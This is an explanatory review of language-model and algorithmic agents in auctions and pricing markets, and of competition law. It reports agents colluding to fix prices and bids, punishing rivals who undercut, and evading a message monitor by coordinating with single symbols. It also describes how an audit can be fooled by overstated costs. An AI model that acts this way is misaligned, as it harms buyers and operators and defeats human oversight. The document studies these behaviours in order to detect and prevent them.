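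*A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) proposes reducing the loss by dividing capacity in proportion to a power of each bid and charging everyone the same price per unit. With the fourth power, the guarantee rises from 75% to 89%. In the two-agent example, the first agent's share rises to 82%, the total value to 1.82 and the price to 0.95. Higher powers bring the guarantee closer to 100%, but the guarantee collapses in the extreme case, where the highest bidders split all the capacity.

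### Gemini agents that lowered their bids together

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on Google's Gemini Pro played Kelly's game. Each agent ran in a separate session and could not see the others' reasoning or values. In the main example, two agents each valued a whole unit of capacity at 2. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and gets half the capacity.

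Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round reached this equilibrium. Agents told to maximize profit over many rounds, without further advice, changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first bids.

Yao and colleagues then coached the agents in the prompt, explaining that if both agents lowered their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. They suggested bidding well below the equilibrium as a signal, matching a rival that bid low, and punishing one that took advantage. In ten-round games, the bids fell from 0.5 toward 0.1. The table shows what such bids imply.

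| Bids | Price | Total value | Total payments | Agents' combined profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

In one game, the agents were bidding 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bidder decided to stay at 0.1, reasoning that its rival would probably match that bid because both would then earn 0.90. But the rival was already earning 1.13, so matching would lower its earnings by 0.23 a round. Matching would make sense only if the rival expected to be punished for not doing so.

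The threat of punishment can keep both agents bidding 0.1. An agent that cheats earns the most in a single round by bidding about 0.35, which raises its profit from 0.90 to 1.21. If the other agent then returns to the equilibrium bid permanently, the cheater earns only 0.50 a round. It gains 0.31 once and loses 0.40 in every later round, so cheating is profitable only near the end of the interaction.

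Yao and colleagues observed punishment and late cheating in a second game, where each agent chose a quantity and the price rose with the total. Two agents cut their quantities from 5 to 3.75 over five rounds. When the researchers made one take 5.625, the other went up to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. In another run, an agent began taking more in the ninth of ten rounds and acted entirely selfishly in the last.

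The bidding experiment shows that a language model can carry out an underbidding scheme. It is weak evidence that a model would invent one, because the prompt described the scheme almost completely. The published plot also shows the final results of only three trials. Still, an owner who wants to save money could write the same prompt in a few lines.

It is also unclear whether people would respond to this advice in the same way. When agents value every unit equally, Kelly's game is the same as a Tullock contest, in which players spend money to raise their chance of winning a prize. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies comparing language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests.

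### What a low price does to the resource

The agents' underbidding never threatened the capacity limit, because the rule always divides exactly the capacity available, but it made the price a poor guide to scarcity. Another unit of capacity would have been worth 2 to the agents, yet the price was only 1 at the Nash equilibrium and then fell toward 0.20. If an operator could add a unit for 0.60, a price of 1 would show that the expansion was worthwhile, but a price of 0.20 would wrongly suggest that it wasn't.

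Yao and colleagues describe the low-bid outcome as maximizing social welfare, but they count payments as losses. A payment is a transfer, since the operator receives what the agents give up. Johari and Tsitsiklis therefore count only the value of the capacity to its users. In the Gemini experiment, both agents valued capacity equally, so every division had a total value of 2, and the entire 0.80 gain in their profits came from the operator's revenue.

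Matching low bids can reduce the total value when the agents value capacity differently. If the unit is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to the other, and both bid 0.1, each gets half and the total value is 1.5. Selfish bidding would have produced 5/3. Yet the agents' combined profit rises from 1.0 to 1.3, so the outcome would look like an improvement if payments were counted as losses. The three-quarters guarantee doesn't apply to these matched bids because it covers only selfish equilibria. With values of 10 and 1, equal bids would achieve 55% of the best total. However, Yao and colleagues found that agents with very different values stopped acting alike and played selfishly, which would limit this loss.

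Lost revenue can itself be a problem if the revenue pays for the resource. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) simulated translation agents that bought work from one another. When winning buyers paid their own bids, a buyer with no rivals lowered its bid to the minimum, and almost no money reached the agents further up the chain. Under another payment rule, weak competition often left those agents unable to cover their computing costs.

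An operator can limit underbidding by adding a constant to the total payments before dividing the capacity. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) includes this variant in its analysis. The operator in effect bids for its own capacity, so agents that all lower their bids get less of it. In the example with two values of 2, if the constant is 0.1, the pair profits most by bidding about 0.17 each. The effective price stays at 0.45, but 22% of the capacity goes unused. About 9% goes unused even if the agents bid selfishly.

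### Publishing individual bids or only the total

Yao and colleagues report that groups of several agents still cooperated when every agent could see each bid, but that agents who saw only the total behaved somewhat erratically and did not reach the cooperative, low-bid outcome. They give no figures for this comparison. With only two agents, seeing the total is equivalent to seeing each bid, because an agent can subtract its own bid to find the other.

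Individual bids make it easier to match a cooperative rival and identify a cheater, though a purely self-interested agent should not care about them, because it can calculate its own profit from the total. The agents' explanations also suggest that they wanted a fair division, which they couldn't judge from the total alone. However, agents in the totals-only condition didn't know how many others were playing either, so the experiment can't show which missing fact mattered.

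The result gives operators some reason to publish the price and the total but not individual bids. Withholding individual bids would deprive agents of little that they need to bid honestly. Ben Mazziane and colleagues proved that, when agents have logarithmic values, several simple bidding rules reach the Nash equilibrium using only the total of the others' bids. The fastest rule was to choose the best reply to the previous round's total. When agents used different rules, the bids sometimes failed to settle, but average profits stayed close to their equilibrium level. It is uncertain whether language models would do as well, given how erratically the Gemini agents behaved.

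Research on other markets also suggests that visible offers can help participants coordinate. *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency* (2026), a study of an Indian online market for farm produce, describes how buyers could use bids to signal which lots they want and then take turns winning. It cautions that such patterns alone don't prove collusion. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues found that some selling agents that saw rivals' past prices kept their own prices high, while others that saw summaries of their own profits moved toward competitive prices.

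When bids are hidden, participants can't check that the operator applied the rule correctly. *BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026), a system for trading radio spectrum, addresses this with cryptography. Each bidder first publishes a code calculated from its bid and later reveals the bid to the auction software, which checks that the two match. The public record contains only the codes. A regulator with access to the bids could audit the auction without revealing them to rivals.

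### Other auctions with language-model bidders

In BLAST, three buyers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash bid for blocks of spectrum, each worth $20 per megahertz to every buyer. The price averaged $16.58 when the winner paid its own bid and $20 when the winner paid the second-highest bid. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) tested electricity trading between households, with language models as both buyers and sellers. Sellers kept asking for slightly more, and buyers accepted because the alternative was to pay a utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

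| Auction | Price | Most a buyer would gain from paying | Price as a share of that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly's rule, one-round instructions | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| Kelly's rule, coached to cooperate | toward 0.20 | 2.00 | toward 10% |
| Spectrum, winner pays own bid | $16.58 | $20 | 83% |
| Spectrum, winner pays second-highest bid | $20.00 | $20 | 100% |
| Household electricity | 18¢ | 20¢ | 90% |

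Buyers pushed the price far below equilibrium only when the prompt suggested it. In the electricity test, the price rose above the equilibrium of 15 cents. But the tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of coaching the buyers. The spectrum buyers were also told how to bid, including to stay close to their true value under the second-price rule, so the $20 average mostly shows that they followed instructions.

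The second-price rule is also vulnerable to joint underbidding. If two of the three spectrum buyers agreed to bid almost nothing, the third could bid $20 and pay almost nothing. Neither of the other two could then profit from breaking the agreement in that auction, because winning would cost at least $20.

Some newer designs leave the bidding to conventional software. In *Conflict-Aware Autonomous Resource Orchestration for 5G Edge Slicing* (2026), a language model turns a network operator's instructions into policies for agents, one for each section of a mobile network. These agents bid for processors and bandwidth in sealed auctions, and the software immediately enforces the result.

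*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes auctions for faster service on busy language-model servers. An algorithm spreads each user's budget across requests, and VCG payments encourage honest bids. In tests, the auction raised the total value of faster service by 12% to 18.6% when requests' values were unrelated to one another, with almost no change in average response time.

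Those payments don't prevent users from underbidding together. Suppose three users each have one request, the requests share no text, and the users value moving from last place to first at 6, 3 and 1. If they bid honestly, they are served in that order and pay 2, 0.5 and nothing. If all three divide their bids by ten, the order stays the same but the payments fall to 0.2, 0.05 and nothing.

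## Collusion among pricing and trading algorithms

The Gemini agents lowered their bids together after their prompt explained how to do so. Other programs have moved prices well away from the competitive level without such advice, and often without communicating. Most of the evidence is about sellers, who gain from high prices.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave the first clear demonstration. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error, to set prices for two competing sellers. Each program kept a table with a score for every price it could charge, given the prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updated the one score it had just tested:

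new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

In the main experiment, α was 0.15, so the newest result got a weight of 15%, and δ was 0.95, so future profits counted heavily. The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually did so less often and instead charged the price with the highest score.

Each unit cost 1 to produce. Sellers who cared only about the current period would both have charged about 1.47, the competitive price in this market, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. The programs usually settled on prices between these levels and earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. With other learning settings, they earned 70% to 90% of it.

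Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Suppose there are 100 potential customers and both sellers charge 1.78, so that each earns 32.3 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.58 earns 35.5 in that period. In the next period, its rival typically cut its own price by 13%, and both sellers charged about 1.55 and earned 25.3 each. The seller that cut first therefore gained 3.2 once and lost 7.0 in the following period alone. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. At least 95% of the price cuts they tested were unprofitable.

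Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a rival's price cut, priced close to the competitive level. This suggests that the threat of punishment kept prices high, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) disputes that explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced both the high prices and the reaction to a cut, then tested the finished programs with learning switched off. They concluded that the punishment deters only cuts that no good optimizer would choose. They argue that prices stay high because the programs never try the profitable cuts. Calvano and colleagues had estimated that a program would gain only about 0.2% by switching to its best possible strategy, so the two papers seem to disagree about how much a smarter seller could earn.

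How to prevent collusion depends on what keeps prices high. Threats to punish undercutting stop working if sellers can't observe each other, whereas prices that stay high only because nobody has tried undercutting should fall once a better pricing program enters the market.

### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to run the sellers in the same kind of market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for its next turn. It was instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor also being a program.

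Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines. The cautious prompt told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The exploratory prompt encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the cautious one. Agents with the cautious prompt also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting increases sales, so their higher prices weren't due to missing that information.

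| Sellers | Average price | Share of a monopoly's extra profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 0% |
| Q-learning | about 1.8 | 85% |
| GPT-4, cautious prompt | sometimes above 1.92 | close to 100% |
| GPT-4, exploratory prompt | 1.69 | 55% |
| GPT-4, exploratory prompt, told to prefer early profits | 1.69 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, cautious prompt | 1.79 | 43% |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 100% |

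Telling the agents to prefer early profits had almost no effect, although it should have made undercutting more attractive. In runs from February 2026, GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, still priced well above the competitive level. In a follow-up study, Fish and colleagues found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the next price by an average of 0.039, and one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Reasoning about price wars was therefore part of the cause, though these effects are small compared with the gap between 1.47 and 1.92.

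The actual punishments were weak. When a competitor lowered its price, an agent with the cautious prompt lowered its own by only about a tenth as much in the next period. In the earlier example, this reaction would cost the undercutting seller about 2, less than the 3.2 it gained. These agents seem to have been avoiding a price war that their competitor was unlikely to start.

When one seller used the cautious prompt and the other used the exploratory one, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the exploratory agent earned more. Owners who test different prompts might therefore drift toward competitive wording, even though they would all earn more if everyone kept the cautious prompt.

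Prompt wording also affected how firms divided a market in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025). Two firms run by Gemini chose how much to produce of two products. Each firm took over one product within two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but they had only partly divided the market after five rounds when it was about dominating the competitor. Specialization isn't always collusion, since it can lower costs, but it leaves each product's buyers with one supplier.

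### Sellers that could send messages

In the experiments above, agents could communicate only through their prices and quantities. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) let sellers send each other messages. Five sellers and five buyers, mostly running on GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the paper treated $90 as the competitive price. The prompt did not suggest how to use the messages, but sellers used them to coordinate their asking prices, which rose above $90 and became more alike.

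They also tested two kinds of pressure. Under monitoring, another model read the messages and could restrict them to five characters. Under profit pressure, the chief executive warned sellers by message that they would be shut down if their margins were too low. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade.

| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, out of 150 |
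| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | about 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | about 58 |
| Messages and profit pressure | $96.26 | $378 | about 23 |
| Messages, monitoring and profit pressure | $96.16 | $450 | about 28 |

The sellers agreed on high prices but had less success getting buyers to pay them. With messages, the average price was just above $90 and sellers earned less than they did without messages, although results varied widely across the ten sessions. All 150 possible trades would have benefited both sides, but most of the potential gains were lost.

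*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes similar behavior across 13 models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, who could send messages but were not told to coordinate. Agents proposed minimum prices, and some took turns at the most profitable trades. OpenAI's o3, one of the models tested, also reviewed the logs. It rated the agents' conduct at 7 or more out of 10 for illegality in 19% of games with Grok 3 Beta and 75% with Grok 4. These ratings depend largely on what the agents wrote and don't measure how far prices rose.

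### Threats and learning errors in financial trading

In financial markets, algorithms can collude by trading less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using Q-learning programs that were given an asset's true value when other investors were not. A program that buys heavily when the asset is cheap pushes the price toward its true value, which leaves less profit for all the programs. If they all trade cautiously, the price takes longer to reach the true value and they share a larger profit.

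The programs became cautious in two ways. One relied on threats, and it occurred when other investors' random trades were too small to hide much of what the programs were doing and the programs' own trades didn't move the price too much. A price far from the expected one suggested that somebody had traded too heavily, and all the programs then traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profits.

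When random trading was heavy, threats no longer deterred aggressive trading, but a learning error shared by the programs did. Suppose a cautious trade always earns $8, while an aggressive one is equally likely to earn $40 or lose $20, for an average gain of $10. A program starts with the correct estimate of $10 and gives half the weight to each new result. After one bad result, its estimate falls to −$5, so it switches to the cautious trade and rarely tries the aggressive one again. After a good result, its estimate rises to $25, so it keeps making the aggressive trade. If the next result is bad, the estimate falls to $2.50. The program therefore corrects overestimates sooner than underestimates.

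More random trading weakened collusion based on threats but strengthened collusion based on learning errors. Making the programs more patient strengthened the threat-based kind and hardly affected the other. Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate.

All the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier. A trader with a better algorithm could profit from the others' errors, but Dou and colleagues argue that nobody would want to start an arms race that ends with minimal profits for everyone. That seems doubtful, because trading firms have long spent heavily on faster systems even though their rivals soon catch up.

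Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" for behavior that involves no agreement or intent. This is a reasonable point about law and blame, but it doesn't change the harm to other investors. Newer programs may also do more than trade cautiously. Goldstein (2026) describes simulations in which programs that plan ahead buy together to create a bubble and then sell together, causing a crash.

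### German gas stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for gas stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used the software from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the level of company headquarters to account for this.

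In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, they found that margins did not change when one station adopted the pricing software but rose by 28% when both did. Better demand forecasts would not easily explain this pattern, because they should also help a station that has no competitor or is the only one with the software.

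However, the dates of adoption are estimates, and the researchers could not examine the software, so they can't tell from their data whether it punished price cuts, avoided trying them, or coordinated prices through a shared supplier. The software probably did not learn from scratch as slowly as Calvano's programs did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German margins took about two years to rise and that prices changed about once an hour. At that pace, a million periods would take 114 years.

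### How far the simulations apply to real markets

One of the sceptics' main objections is that pricing algorithms learn slowly. Calvano's programs typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, and what they learned was mostly specific to one competitor. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time, so the earlier training helped. The objection is weaker for financial markets, which can go through a million periods in days or hours, and for language models, which need no training of this kind. Fish's agents reached high prices within 300 periods.

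The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) raises further doubts. In some studies, Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude, and in another, collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market. There is also little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices. This last objection is weaker for language models, since Fish and colleagues report that some companies, including airlines, have begun using generative AI for pricing.

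The small number of sellers is a more serious limitation. In Calvano's simulations, the profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and Fish's pricing experiments had only two sellers. These results are much more relevant to a market with a few large cloud providers than to one with hundreds of small suppliers, where a seller that undercut the others would gain more customers and be harder to identify and punish.

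Real markets are also less predictable. Calvano's programs still achieved a gain of 70% when demand varied considerably at random, but less than 60% when one seller kept entering and leaving the market. In the second case, punishments were milder and price cuts were often profitable.

### Idle capacity and overload

Collusion among sellers wastes capacity, though it doesn't threaten a capacity limit. In the market that Calvano and Fish used, 100 potential customers buy about 94 units at the competitive price and 73 at the monopoly price. If the sellers had built capacity for 94 units, more than a fifth of it would stand idle at the monopoly price. At GPT-5.2's average price of 1.79, customers would buy about 82 units and 13% of capacity would stand idle. A price that stays far above cost while capacity is idle is a warning sign of collusion but not proof, because sellers may be keeping a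 reserve or recovering the cost of their equipment.

Buyers who hold a posted price down can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the three agents sharing 16 units start at the clearing price of 0.5, and the operator updates the price with a step of 0.03. The agents agree to take only 12 units for three rounds:

| Round | Price | Units requested | Agents' combined value minus payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
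| 1 | 0.50 | 12 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 12 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 12 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 57 | 17.2 |

In the fourth round they request more than three times the capacity. Over the four rounds they gain about 41.5, compared with 27.9 if they had bought 16 units at 0.5 each time. A hard cap of 16 would prevent the overload but not the manipulation, and they would still gain about 37. The Gemini agents' underbidding under Kelly's rule posed no risk of overload.

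### What reduces collusion

Adding sellers reduces collusion, but going from two to four left more than half of the profit gain in place. Variety among the algorithms may help more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language models colluded readily, but a language model paired with a Q-learning program did not. The language model tried to signal cooperation through its prices, but the other program did not respond. Mixing similar agents is less effective. Fish's agents kept prices high even with different prompts, and when Agrawal and colleagues combined GPT-4.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average price was between those of the two models on their own. Operators also have little control over which software independent owners choose.

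Hiding competitors' prices should weaken threats, as the results for programs without memory suggest. Removing the message channel also helped in the double auction, where sellers without it stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. But hiding prices makes it harder for buyers to compare offers, and it would not correct a shared learning error. Adding random noise to prices could make such errors worse, as noise did in Dou's simulations.

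The auction format matters too, though the prompt can matter as much. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents compete for an item that was worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. When the prompt stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, which implies a winning bid of about 77% of that value. When it stressed that higher bids win more often, the agents bid almost the full value. An operator can choose the auction but not the bidders' prompts, so a minimum price protects more dependably against low bids. A maximum price can similarly discourage sellers from withholding capacity, as in California. Independent sellers can't burn the revenue the way Ethereum does, because they need it to cover their costs.

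Monitoring sellers' messages has had mixed results. In the double auction, it lowered the average price from $90.52 to $86.24, but it made almost no difference when the chief executive was demanding higher margins. After the monitor restricted messages to five characters, some sellers still coordinated using single symbols, such as a downward arrow for a lower price.

An operator can instead audit the prices themselves. One method calculates a seller's regret, or how much more it could have earned by pricing differently. A seller that passes up profitable price cuts has high regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows how a seller could escape detection by overstating its costs. In one example, the seller's true cost was 0.1 and its regret was 0.012, twice the illustrative limit of 0.006. When the auditor believed the cost could be 0.3, the estimated regret fell to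 0.003 and the seller passed. The method therefore suits resources whose costs an outsider can check, which may include electricity and standard computing hardware.

Jain and Kiran propose that companies disclose their pricing prompts and test them in simulations before use. Simulations look more useful than disclosure, because Fish's cautious prompt would probably seem harmless to a regulator. Asking the model is no substitute for simulation. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

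### Competition law in 2026

Competition law in the United States and Europe generally prohibits companies from coordinating prices, but it does not prohibit high prices that each company sets independently. Companies whose algorithms settle on high prices without communicating are therefore difficult to prosecute. Sellers that exchange messages to fix prices leave much clearer evidence, though courts may still have to decide when messages between programs count as an agreement between their owners.

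US cases have mostly involved competitors that use the same software supplier. In March 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told a court that hotels cannot use algorithms to evade competition law. The Justice Department also accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of helping landlords share private data and align their prices. But in August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for a group of Las Vegas hotels, finding that licensing the same pricing software did not by itself restrain competition. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms more directly, but its main ban applies only when they are part of an agreement or conspiracy.

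In May 2026 a Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance," Fish and colleagues report. The warning puts responsibility on the owner, but it doesn't settle what happens when two owners separately give language models innocent instructions and prices rise anyway. The operator of a private marketplace has more freedom, because it can require sellers to pass an audit without having to prove that they had an agreement.
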